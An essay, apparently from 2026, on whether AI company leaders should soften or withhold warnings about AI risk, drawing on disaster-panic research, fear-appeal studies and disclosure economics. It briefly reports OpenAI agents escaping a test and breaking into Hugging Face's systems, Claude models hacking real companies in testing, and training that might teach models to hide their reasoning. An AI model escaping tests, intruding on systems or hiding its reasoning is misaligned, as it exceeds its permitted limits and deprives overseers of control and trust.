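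Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on, said in a May 2026 interview that it was the industry's job "not to scare everybody" (transcript in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, 2026). His greatest concern was that "science fiction stories" would make AI so unpopular in the United States, or people so afraid of it, that they would not use it. He thought the country had benefited from the last industrial revolution because it applied the technology, and that it could lose its lead if it did not apply AI.

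Huang isn't describing panic here either, and Nvidia would lose money if he is right. On the podcast No Priors, he made a less obviously self-serving argument, that constant talk of doom scares people away from investing in making AI safer and more useful. According to PC Gamer, he also conceded that doomers were saying "a lot of very sensible things". His argument would be stronger with evidence that frightened investors spend less on safety, since fear could also make them spend more.

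Hassabis took a milder view at Davos. When the moderator asked whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing "stupid things", he said there was "definitely a risk" but called the fear "kind of reasonable", mentioning jobs and livelihoods. He wanted the industry to build more things that are plainly good for the world, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and to demonstrate such benefits as well as talk about them. He did not ask anyone in that answer to tone down warnings.

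Amodei also expects a backlash against AI, which he thinks "could be a corrective", although unfocused and often aimed at the wrong problems. He worries about public anger and perhaps civil unrest, but he expects them to come from concentrated wealth and from job losses, which careful wording will do little to relieve.

Two other remarks concern governments or companies gaining too much power because people are afraid. Amodei writes that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an "autocratic surveillance state". Altman thinks that fear of AI escaping human control could help put it in the hands of a few people or companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*. Like the fear of panic, these are worries that an excessive response to danger will make things worse. But lawmakers can better choose a proportionate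 response if they know how likely an attack is than if they have to guess, so this is an argument for giving them estimates.

### Altman's "pragmatic centrists"

By September 2026, Altman was warning about OpenAI's own coming models while trying not to sound too alarming. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he said the models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on safety to set the pace of OpenAI's work from then on. But he also said things had "gone quite well so far" and that he did not want to go "too doomer".

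On stage at the same summit, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists". He said the company wanted to be accurate and to avoid both "blind optimism" and doomerism.

Altman did not say what harm he thought a more alarming statement would do, so attributing this remark to a fear of panic, fatalism, violence or backlash would be a guess. He gave accuracy as his reason, which is a good reason to avoid exaggerating in either direction but doesn't justify describing the next models in terms as vague as "sobering". Calling yourself a centrist doesn't make you accurate, because the truth may not lie halfway between the optimists and the doomers.

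Other people in the industry were more specific that month. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade.

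Hubinger was mainly discussing AI that escapes control, rather than people who misuse it. Still, his estimate includes a number, an outcome and a deadline, and none of these would help an attacker. A company that found his tone too frightening could put the same estimate in calmer words, but replacing the estimate with "sobering" would remove information.

### Did the companies start the alarm themselves?

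A few days after the April attack, Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer objected to Altman's request for calm. He condemned the violence and agreed that words have power, but argued in *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* that AI leaders had spent a decade raising the alarm. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in 2025 he compared the work to the Manhattan Project.

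Newton thought the public had begun to believe these warnings. If the threat might be that great, he asked, shouldn't we expect people to "(non-violently) freak out" at some point? Strong fear isn't the same as panic, and someone who demands new laws after hearing of a deadly danger may be behaving sensibly.

Newton's other complaint was that OpenAI resists oversight. The company lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. It had a subpoena delivered to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, California's AI transparency law, while investigating whether its rival Elon Musk was influencing nonprofits like the advocate's. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or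 intentionally.

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, links this record to the risk of violence. He argues that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. If he is right, a company that fears violence should both ask for calmer language and welcome effective oversight.

Altman has a good reply to the first complaint. Warning of a grave danger is consistent with asking people not to throw firebombs, and Altman repeated in the same post that fear was justified. His older warnings were also mostly about AI escaping control, so they don't commit him to describing every biological or cyber danger in the most frightening terms.

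OpenAI's defence on oversight is weaker. A company can oppose a badly written bill without opposing all regulation, and lobbying is a normal part of democratic politics. In June OpenAI proposed stricter federal vetting of AI models. In September Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted OpenAI to have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, but admitted it did not yet have one.

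But that same month Alex Bores, a New York legislator and AI critic, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Fear of causing panic or violence is a poor reason to oppose such audits, because auditors can examine frightening evidence without publishing it.

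## Does frank talk about danger cause panic or fatalism?

Frank warnings rarely cause mass panic, and on average they make people slightly more willing to act. They work better when they include ways to reduce the danger. Gloomy messages can put off people who already doubted the danger, and experiments are too small to show whether a warning might push one listener in many millions towards violence. Leaders can use the research to decide how to word a warning, but it gives them little reason to leave out facts.

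### How often do people panic?

Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters for decades and found very little. The University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and concluded that panic was of very little practical importance, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. Mawson (2005) adds that mass panic is uncommon in combat and air raids, and that people in danger often help one another.

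People in disasters are usually frightened, but fear seldom makes them trample each other. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes research by Norris Johnson on a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. Johnson found that people in both crowds felt strong emotions, but most cooperated instead of competing ruthlessly.

An AI warning is more like a news broadcast than a fire, because the audience hears about a danger it can't see. The most famous broadcast said to have caused panic is the 1938 American radio play about a Martian invasion. Quarantelli points out that only about 12 percent of the audience thought it might be real news, and that the stories of listeners fleeing wildly came from sensational newspaper reports.

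Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictional news report about a nuclear accident. Other media were reporting widespread panic within the hour. Researchers surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10 percent had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1 percent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

These two cases are good evidence that journalists exaggerate panic, but weaker evidence about how people would react to a real warning, since most listeners didn't believe either broadcast. More people might believe a warning from the head of an AI company.

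### Which exceptions does an AI warning resemble?

According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when four conditions occur together: they think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing quickly, flight seems to be the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help.

Crowd crushes meet some of these conditions, but they can kill without any panic. People at the back push forward because they can't see that those at the front are unable to breathe.

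Bank runs are a better example of fear making things worse. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If customers expect others to withdraw their money, each is safer withdrawing first, and together they can ruin a bank that might have survived. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion. An honest announcement set off a run, but the bank's losses were real and many customers had more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered.

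| Condition for panic | Fire in a crowded club | Bank run | General warning that AI could help someone make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of being trapped | Yes | Yes, for people's savings | No |
| Ways out closing quickly | Yes | Yes, the bank may run out of cash | No |
| Flight seems the only way to survive | Often | Withdrawing first seems the only safe choice | No, there is nothing yet to flee from |
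| Nobody available to help | Sometimes | Deposit insurance helps, up to a limit | No, governments and health agencies have time to act |

A general warning about pathogens meets none of these conditions. A warning that hackers are using AI to empty accounts at a particular bank might meet several. So might a warning that a city's water will fail tonight, because residents who expect others to buy up the bottled water have a reason to buy it first. Fear of panic is therefore most reasonable when a warning is specific and urgent and people could compete for something scarce. Leaders' public warnings about AI have mostly been neither specific nor urgent.

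Quarantelli also notes that people flee when they still hope to escape, and don't panic when they believe they are completely trapped, for instance in a sunken submarine. Fatalism is almost the opposite of panic, since it comes from believing that nothing will help. A leader who fears both should not expect the same remedy to prevent them.

### Elite panic

People in charge keep expecting panic even though it is rare. Clarke, an American sociologist, blames disaster films in which people climb over friends and family to save themselves, and says that officials spread the same image of panic.

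Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, proposed that researchers should also look at the people in charge, who can fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. The paper uses examples such as the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and calls its argument "evocative, not definitive". The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* uses Clarke and Chess's term "elite panic" for a fearful distrust of the public that leads officials to restrict information. It argues that even helpful behaviour can seem threatening to leaders, because citizens who organize themselves no longer depend on their leaders.

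The idea only partly fits AI leaders, since they have repeatedly warned the public and seldom say they fear mass panic. It fits better when they talk about a political backlash, because an executive who treats voters' demands for strict rules as panic may be mistaking a threat to the company's freedom for a threat to public order.

Elites might also overreact to an AI disaster. Amodei worries that governments could respond to AI-driven terrorism by building a surveillance state, which would be what Clarke and Chess call elites panicking.

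### When does fear lead to action?

The extended parallel process model is a well-known psychological account of when fear helps and when it leads people to avoid a subject. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems serious, they then consider whether the recommended action would work ("response efficacy") and whether they could carry it out ("self-efficacy").

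Suppose a mayor warns of an attack on the city's water supply. A resident who thinks stored water would help, and has room for it, buys some containers. A resident who thinks nothing would help is still afraid, and can reduce that fear only by ignoring the warning or deciding that the mayor is exaggerating. In the model, the first response is called danger control and the second is called fear control.

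Experiments support a milder version of this theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. In each study, some people saw a frightening message and others saw a less frightening one or none, and the researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages had a small effect, moving people 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended. The average person who saw one ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect.

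Messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they also said that the recommended action would work or that the audience could do it, and 0.21 when they didn't. So warnings without that assurance were less effective, but they didn't backfire on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably made things worse.

That average includes some failures. In one study, a message urging people with bulimia to seek help had a large positive effect (1.40) when it said that asking for help would be easy, but a negative effect (-0.60) when it said that asking would be hard. These figures are very uncertain because each comparison involved only 22 people, but the pattern is what the model predicts.

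A later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy. It covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, partly from the same studies. Fear appeals with a statement that the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those without one. Telling people they were able to take the action made no clear difference. Under the model, both kinds of reassurance should matter, so this result supports only half of it.

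Bigsby and Albarracín also come closest in this literature to testing fatalism. In 17 comparisons, the message cast doubt on the remedy it recommended, for example by saying that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. These messages still moved people slightly in the recommended direction (0.23). But saying that a remedy may fail is much weaker than saying that nothing can save you, which is the belief Amodei calls self-fulfilling.

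These experiments are also an imperfect guide to AI. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health, where people can often protect themselves by getting a vaccine or giving up smoking. The average effect was only 0.06 for the 11 comparisons about the environment or society. Nobody can personally stop a stranger from making a pathogen, and people facing a shared danger like this mostly have to rely on governments and companies. They therefore need to believe that public pressure works.

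### What did a gloomy climate message do?

Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a shared danger that individuals can do little about. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a literary passage.

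The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a dull task. In the task, people searched through numbers on up to eight pages, and each page they finished paid for a real tree.

The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. It didn't clearly reduce average support for policies, but people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group.

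This could be a sign of fatalism, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have felt that planting trees was futile. They also suggest that people who had already spent several minutes on a text may have wanted to finish the survey, since the tree task came last and the approaches that reduced tree planting took longest to complete. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time, so wanting to finish may not be the whole explanation.

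The text did reduce support for climate policies among doubters, people whose belief in climate change started at 65 or below on a 100-point scale. Average belief was about 86, so this affected a minority. The finding may matter more for AI, where a larger share of the audience may be sceptical about catastrophe.

A second analysis, *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* (Spampatti and Doell, 2025), looked at the 5,167 people who read the gloomy text. These readers felt more anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt afterwards, and less hope. A higher combined score for the five negative emotions predicted more belief, support for policies, sharing and effort. Indifference predicted weaker belief and less action more strongly than helplessness did.

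This is some evidence against the fear that frank talk causes fatalism, but it is only a correlation. People who already cared about the climate may have been more upset by the text and also more willing to plant trees.

Hope may still help if it concerns what people can do. Geiger, Swim and Gasper found that feeling hopeful about taking action predicted people's intention to take it, while anxiety and helplessness did not. This hope differs from reassurance that everything will probably be fine.

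### What happens when the warning is about AI?

Experiments on AI warnings are fewer and mostly measure opinions just after people read something. The most relevant one, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI risk.

The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent chose the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers also found this article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

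All three articles increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful one increased it most, partly by making people more confident that regulation would work. The fearful one had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful and fearful articles both made people more likely to look for more information and discuss the subject, which is evidence against widespread fatalism. Like the health research, these results suggest that fear persuades people that a danger is serious, and that a believable remedy makes them more willing to support action.

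Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some people read news headlines about existential threats, while others read headlines about present harms or benefits, or no headlines at all. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

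This is good evidence against distraction, but we can learn little about fatalism from it. The second experiment also measured people's feelings about AI and their support for policies, but the article does not report those results.

Other research suggests that warning people about extinction is a poor way to get them involved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them in every demographic group, and that risks to jobs and children had the most. This doesn't show that the existential risk message made people hopeless, since they may have found it remote or unbelievable.

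Jobs were also the most common fear when *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Reduced employment came up 144 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. Biological weapons did not appear as a separate theme. People in this sample therefore seldom raised, unprompted, the danger that many AI leaders privately fear most.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports that conservatives and liberals in focus groups that summer responded well to a message that began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then described future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and the findings don't compare this message with the same one in another order, so they offer a useful suggestion but don't show that this order works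 better.

People who are very worried about AI also tend to want something done about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared uncontrollable AI also tended to worry that there was too little regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on surveys taken before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70 percent for the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development continued unimpeded. Yet 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority.

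People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and agreeing with a statement takes no effort. Still, the survey is evidence against using "doomerism" broadly, because these people thought disaster was likely and wanted to prevent it.

Positive messages about AI can also change which policies people support. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI technology. The study covered energy and the environment, not terrorism, but a company that emphasizes benefits to calm people may also be reducing support for rules that would bind it.

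### Could warnings cause violence?

None of these experiments can show whether warnings cause violence, because the effect would be too rare to detect. If researchers showed a warning to 10,800 people, as many as took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and nobody became violent, they still couldn't rule out a true rate as high as about one in 3,600. At that rate, the same warning would make nearly 28,000 out of 100 million people violent, though the real number is surely far lower.

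Real attacks don't settle the question either. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home had a document about extinction, and a note about data centres was left at the Indianapolis councillor's home. These suggest motives, but they can't show what either attacker would have done without hearing a warning. Someone who is already angry may adopt whichever cause is prominent, and without AI as a cause might have attacked someone else or nobody.

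Better evidence would compare many people or places over time. For example, researchers could check whether threats against AI companies rise after prominent warnings, and whether they rise more than threats against other unpopular industries. They would still need to separate the effects of the warnings from those of other news, such as layoffs.

Fear of violence, like fear of guiding attackers, is therefore about the rare listener who behaves differently from everyone else. Leaders can reasonably take precautions that sacrifice little, such as not calling their rivals murderers, without proof that they are needed. That reasoning doesn't extend to hiding test results, which sacrifices far more.

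### What COVID-19 shows about reassurance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, President Donald Trump played down the danger to prevent panic. In February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward privately that the virus was deadlier than flu, but in public he compared it to flu. In March he told Woodward that he liked playing it down because he didn't want to create a panic. The public learned of these conversations in September, when Trump defended himself by saying that a leader should show confidence. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, had also urged people to go about their lives early in the pandemic, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

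The feared panic did not happen, even after people learned how serious COVID-19 was. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) points out that residents of Wuhan, Milan and New York were very frightened but did not riot or loot shops when their cities locked down. It is an essay rather than a systematic study, and it deals with the worst kinds of disorder. Shoppers in many countries did strip the shelves of toilet paper, a small version of a bank run. But official reassurance hadn't prevented that, and shops could deal with it by limiting how much each customer bought.

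The effect on trust is harder to measure because Americans were already sharply divided about Trump, and the pandemic, the economy and an election campaign were all affecting their opinions at once. Nobody can tell from this case how much his admission reduced trust.

It is easier to see why such an admission should reduce trust. Reassurance is useful only if the speaker would say something different if the danger were real. If a mayor says "there is no cause for alarm" before every storm, large or small, residents learn nothing from it. Once people know that a leader plays down danger to keep them calm, they have good reason to ignore that leader's reassurance even when it is true.

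AI companies depend heavily on being believed when they say a model is safe enough to release. If they became known for softening bad news, those statements would be less useful to everyone, including the companies. The comparison with COVID-19 has limits, because being vague about a danger is not the same as denying it, and AI leaders have often been accused of exaggerating. Playing down the virus also discouraged precautions people could have taken that day, while a warning about AI usually gives the public less to do immediately.

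### What should a warning include?

The evidence for adding a remedy is fairly strong, since it comes from two large analyses and fits the results of the experiment on AI articles. The remedy has to be believable, and for AI it will often be something that governments or companies must do. For example, the warning "AI could help someone make a pathogen" is stronger when followed by "and checking DNA orders would make that harder." A leader can add the remedy without removing anything from the warning.

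Neither analysis tested the effect of including uncertainty, so the case for including it rests more on honesty than on these experiments. A company that is 60 percent confident that an attack will happen within two years should give that number. A stated probability makes clear that the outcome isn't certain, which directly counters fatalism and gives the company some protection against accusations of raising a false alarm.

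Some evidence supports leaving out the most frightening language. In 21 samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between messages meant to cause moderate fear and those meant to cause a great deal. A leader could therefore probably leave out a vivid description of people dying in hospital corridors without making the warning less persuasive.

The research gives much weaker support for withholding evidence or estimates. The AI experiments varied the tone and subject of a message, but did not compare people who saw a company's test results with people who didn't. Some results might still frighten people badly, but the research gives no reason to expect panic or fatalism, and it suggests trying calmer wording and offering a credible remedy before withholding information.

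Silence is easiest to justify as a short delay before an urgent warning that could start a run on something scarce. A company that learns of an imminent attack on a bank might reasonably wait a few hours while the bank and its regulator arrange to protect customers' money. The risk of a run would not justify keeping the attack secret once those arrangements were in place.

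## How can a reader tell restraint from evasion?

Silence alone rarely shows whether a company is protecting the public or itself. Readers can learn more by checking whether the company's reason fits what it withheld, whether it shares the details privately with defenders, and whether it also publishes news that hurts it. Each test provides only weak evidence, because a company with something to hide can pass any of them and an honest one can fail some.

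### Why silence is ambiguous

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a seller knows how good its product is and decides whether to tell buyers. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why buyers should sometimes treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five job applicants got exam marks of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. They can show the employer their mark or hide it, but they can't forge it. If all five hid their marks, the employer would assume that each had the average, 50, so the applicants with 90 and 70 do better by showing theirs. The average of the three hidden marks is now 30, so the applicant with 50 shows theirs too. The average then falls to 20, so the applicant with 30 does the same. Only the applicant with 10 still hides their mark, and the employer can work out that it is the lowest.

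If AI companies were in this position, a company that published no evidence for a claim would be admitting its evidence was weak. But the argument works only if showing a mark has no downside and the employer knows everyone has one.

In Robert Verrecchia's model (1983), disclosure is costly, for instance because rivals can use the information. A firm discloses its news only if it is good enough to justify the cost, so some silent firms have fairly good news. In Ronald Dye's model (1985), investors don't know whether a manager has any news to share, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has none.

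AI companies face both obstacles. Anthropic may have had no good uplift figure to publish in 2023, which is Dye's case. The danger of guiding attackers works like Verrecchia's disclosure cost, except that most of the harm falls on the public. Silence is then even harder to interpret, because in Verrecchia's model a firm with excellent news publishes it anyway, whereas a responsible AI company would keep a dangerous laboratory procedure secret however impressive it was. A silent company with weak evidence therefore looks the same as one with the strongest evidence.

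### How often is a plea of hazard true?

Imagine 100 firms that each make a claim about the dangers of AI (the numbers are invented). Sixty have strong evidence and 40 have weak evidence. In both groups, the details are hazardous in 25 percent of cases. Firms with strong evidence withhold the details only when they are hazardous, while firms with weak evidence always withhold them. Every firm that withholds details says they are too dangerous to publish.

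| | Details are hazardous | Details are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence (60 firms) | 15 stay silent | 45 publish |
| Weak evidence (40 firms) | 10 stay silent | 30 stay silent |

Of the 55 silent firms, 25 are telling the truth about the hazard, so a reader who accused all 55 of inventing it would be wrong 45 percent of the time. Readers still have good reason to be suspicious, because 40 of the 55 have weak evidence.

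Now suppose someone checks these pleas, exposes 80 percent of the false ones and forces those firms to publish. That removes 24 of the 30 false pleas and leaves 31 silent firms. The plea is true for 25 of the 31, or 81 percent, so readers can usually believe it. Yet 16 of the 31, about half, still have weak evidence. Ten of those 16 do have hazardous details, and the other six made false pleas that the check missed.

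Even after a perfect check, 10 of the 25 firms still silent would have weak evidence. That is 40 percent, the same share as among all 100 firms. Confirming that a hazard is real shows that a firm has a good reason for silence, but not whether its claim is well supported. Someone, usually an outside reviewer, has to examine the evidence itself to determine that.

The result also depends on how often the details are hazardous. If they were hazardous in 60 percent of cases, as they might be for laboratory procedures, the claim that publishing is unsafe would be true for 79 percent of silent firms even without a check. At 5 percent, which is probably too high for estimates of the odds, it would be true for only 12 percent. A company that says "we can't publish this safely" therefore deserves more belief when it withholds a procedure than when it withholds a forecast.

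Readers can't force anyone to publish, and their own tests are less accurate than the check in this example. If a test passes 90 percent of true pleas and half of false ones, a plea that passes has a 60 percent chance of being true, up from 45 percent before the test. Passing a second, equally accurate test would raise that to 73 percent, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. They might not be, since skilled publicists could help a company pass both tests with a false plea.

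### Does the reason cover what the company withheld?

A reader can ask whether an attacker could use the specific information that is missing, or whether it could cause panic even if the company stated it calmly. This is probably the most useful test because it requires only the company's public statements. It also works well when a company gives one reason for many omissions, since the reason often applies to only some of them.

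Outsiders can still misjudge an item they haven't seen, such as a table that sounds harmless but would show an attacker where a model is most reliable. A company may also have an innocent reason for withholding something that its stated reason doesn't cover, such as a promise of confidentiality to a victim. Even when the stated reason does fit, it may not be the company's motive. The company might be glad to withhold a dangerous procedure because the same page shows that its safeguards failed.

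### Do vetted defenders get it, and is there an end date?

A company that really fears attackers will want vaccine developers, software maintainers or government testers to have the details.

Private sharing can look better than it is, because the company chooses the recipients, may require them to keep quiet, and can favour people who depend on it for funding or early access to models. For instance, the public learned little from Anthropic's private briefings in 2023 beyond what the company was already saying. Sharing is more convincing when the recipients include a critic and are free to say whether they agree. But a company may be sharing details with an intelligence agency and be unable to say so, so a lack of visible sharing is weak evidence of evasion.

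An end date for secrecy is useful because outsiders can check whether the company keeps to it. End dates suit software flaws better than pathogen recipes, which may never be safe to publish. A reader who insists on a date will therefore be most suspicious of some of the best-justified secrets. For these, a company can promise to review the decision every year or name a development that would change it, such as an effective vaccine.

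A company can also choose a disclosure date that serves its own interests. If a trade secret loses its value after six months, a six-month delay protects it for as long as it is valuable and still looks temporary.

### Do investors, lawmakers and the public hear the same thing?

A chief executive can reasonably give senators more detail than he gives the public, but he should give every audience the same judgement of how serious the danger is. If he tells senators that an attack is likely within two years, investors that the risk is manageable, and the public that AI raises important questions, he is misleading at least one of these audiences.

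Differences in tone reveal less than they seem to. In documents for investors, lawyers list every danger that might later lead to a lawsuit, so an alarming list may not reflect what the company's leaders expect. The law also restricts how companies promote themselves while preparing to sell shares, which can make executives unusually guarded. This matters now because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings in July, with expected values of more than $1 trillion each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

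A company can also pass this test by being equally vague with everyone.

### Does the company publish unwelcome news, and does silence cost it anything?

A company that publishes its failures is easier to believe when it withholds something else. Saying that its model is dangerously powerful doesn't count as publishing a failure, because it also advertises the model. Mistakes that nobody would boast about are better evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged two that outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering. It had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in some training runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Its staff had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

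Even so, a company can admit small mistakes so that people will trust its silence about large ones. It may also publish bad news only because a journalist or a victim was about to.

Silence is useful evidence of restraint when it requires a sacrifice that an evasive company would be unwilling to make, such as delaying a profitable product because the company can't yet explain safely how it controls the danger. Withholding an embarrassing test result while still selling the product requires no such sacrifice. However, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much a company has given up. Anthropic lost some sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it also got a great deal of attention, which may have been worth more than the sales.

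Cheap silence can be sincere too. Keeping a pathogen recipe secret costs a company almost nothing, and it should do so anyway.

### Can the company defend its secrecy in public?

The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Secrets*, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), argue that those who keep information from the public should publicly defend the policy of secrecy. For example, a city can keep the number plates of its unmarked police cars secret and still debate whether police should use such cars. Thompson calls this second-order publicity. People don't learn the secret, but they know what kind of secret it is and can argue about whether anyone should keep it.

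An AI company could meet this demand by publishing rules that explain what it withholds, who decides, who else sees the information and when it will reconsider, but it would then have to answer critics of those rules. Anthropic's separate grounds for redacting a risk report are a start because people can debate each one, whereas OpenAI's phrase combining intellectual property with safety leaves less to debate.

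Thompson was writing about democratic governments, whose officials act on behalf of citizens. Nobody expects a restaurant to hold a public debate about its secret recipe. Demanding such a debate is much more reasonable when a company's secrets concern a danger to people who never chose to buy its product, and AI companies say their products pose such a danger.

A company can technically satisfy the demand by publishing a rule broad enough to cover anything. It can also publish a good rule and ignore it. Outsiders then depend on employees to report the violation, so it is important that employees are free to speak.

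### GPT-4's two reasons

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, how OpenAI had assembled the training data, and the training method. OpenAI attributed all of these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

The safety reason fits some items on the list. A detailed training method could help someone build a similar model without safeguards. It is harder to see how an attacker would use the number of parameters alone, which measures the model's size, though a rival might learn something from it. Details of the training data would also interest rivals, and authors who wanted to know whether OpenAI had used their work. OpenAI could have made its position much clearer by giving a reason for each item.

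OpenAI did better on some of the other tests. It said it planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It also published an account of the model's dangers, with examples of harmful answers from an early version. That account was based partly on red teaming by more than 50 experts. OpenAI was far more open about what the model could do than about how it was made.

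Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, largely settled the question of motive in an interview with The Verge that week. He said safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that this would change. By the definition used so far, withholding something to protect sales is evasion. OpenAI was unusually candid about it in the interview, but the report gave the two reasons equal prominence, so anyone who read only the report could easily have overestimated the role of safety.

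### OpenAI's economic research

A dispute over OpenAI's research on jobs is easier to judge in one respect. Nobody can use a forecast of unemployment to make a weapon, so fear of guiding attackers plays no part in the dispute.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes Wired's December report on the dispute. Wired's sources said at least one other team member had also left. Some anonymous insiders and experts suggested that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as lost jobs and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage made a milder complaint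 when he left OpenAI in 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. He said the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

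Friedlander's reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a team can grow and still publish only the good news. Kwon's reply is more interesting, because he may have meant that a company which finds a problem should also work on solving it. Research on frightening messages supports offering a remedy along with a warning. That is a reason to add a remedy to a study of job losses, or perhaps to delay the study briefly, but it doesn't justify leaving the study unpublished. If Kwon meant that OpenAI should consider how its findings affect public opinion of AI, he was describing the advocacy that Cunningham objected to.

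The evidence against OpenAI has gaps as well. eWeek's account doesn't identify a specific study that the company blocked, and people who leave a company after a disagreement tell one side of it. Counting OpenAI's positive and negative papers wouldn't show whether it blocked research either, since AI may have had mostly positive effects in the areas its economists studied.

OpenAI could do more to answer the charge by publishing a list of its economic studies when they begin, including the question each is meant to answer. Readers would then notice if a study of job losses was never published. Medical researchers register trials for the same reason. The list would contain no results, so it would be hard to argue that it would cause panic. OpenAI could leave out any study whose title would reveal a trade secret.

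### Google DeepMind's unpublished papers

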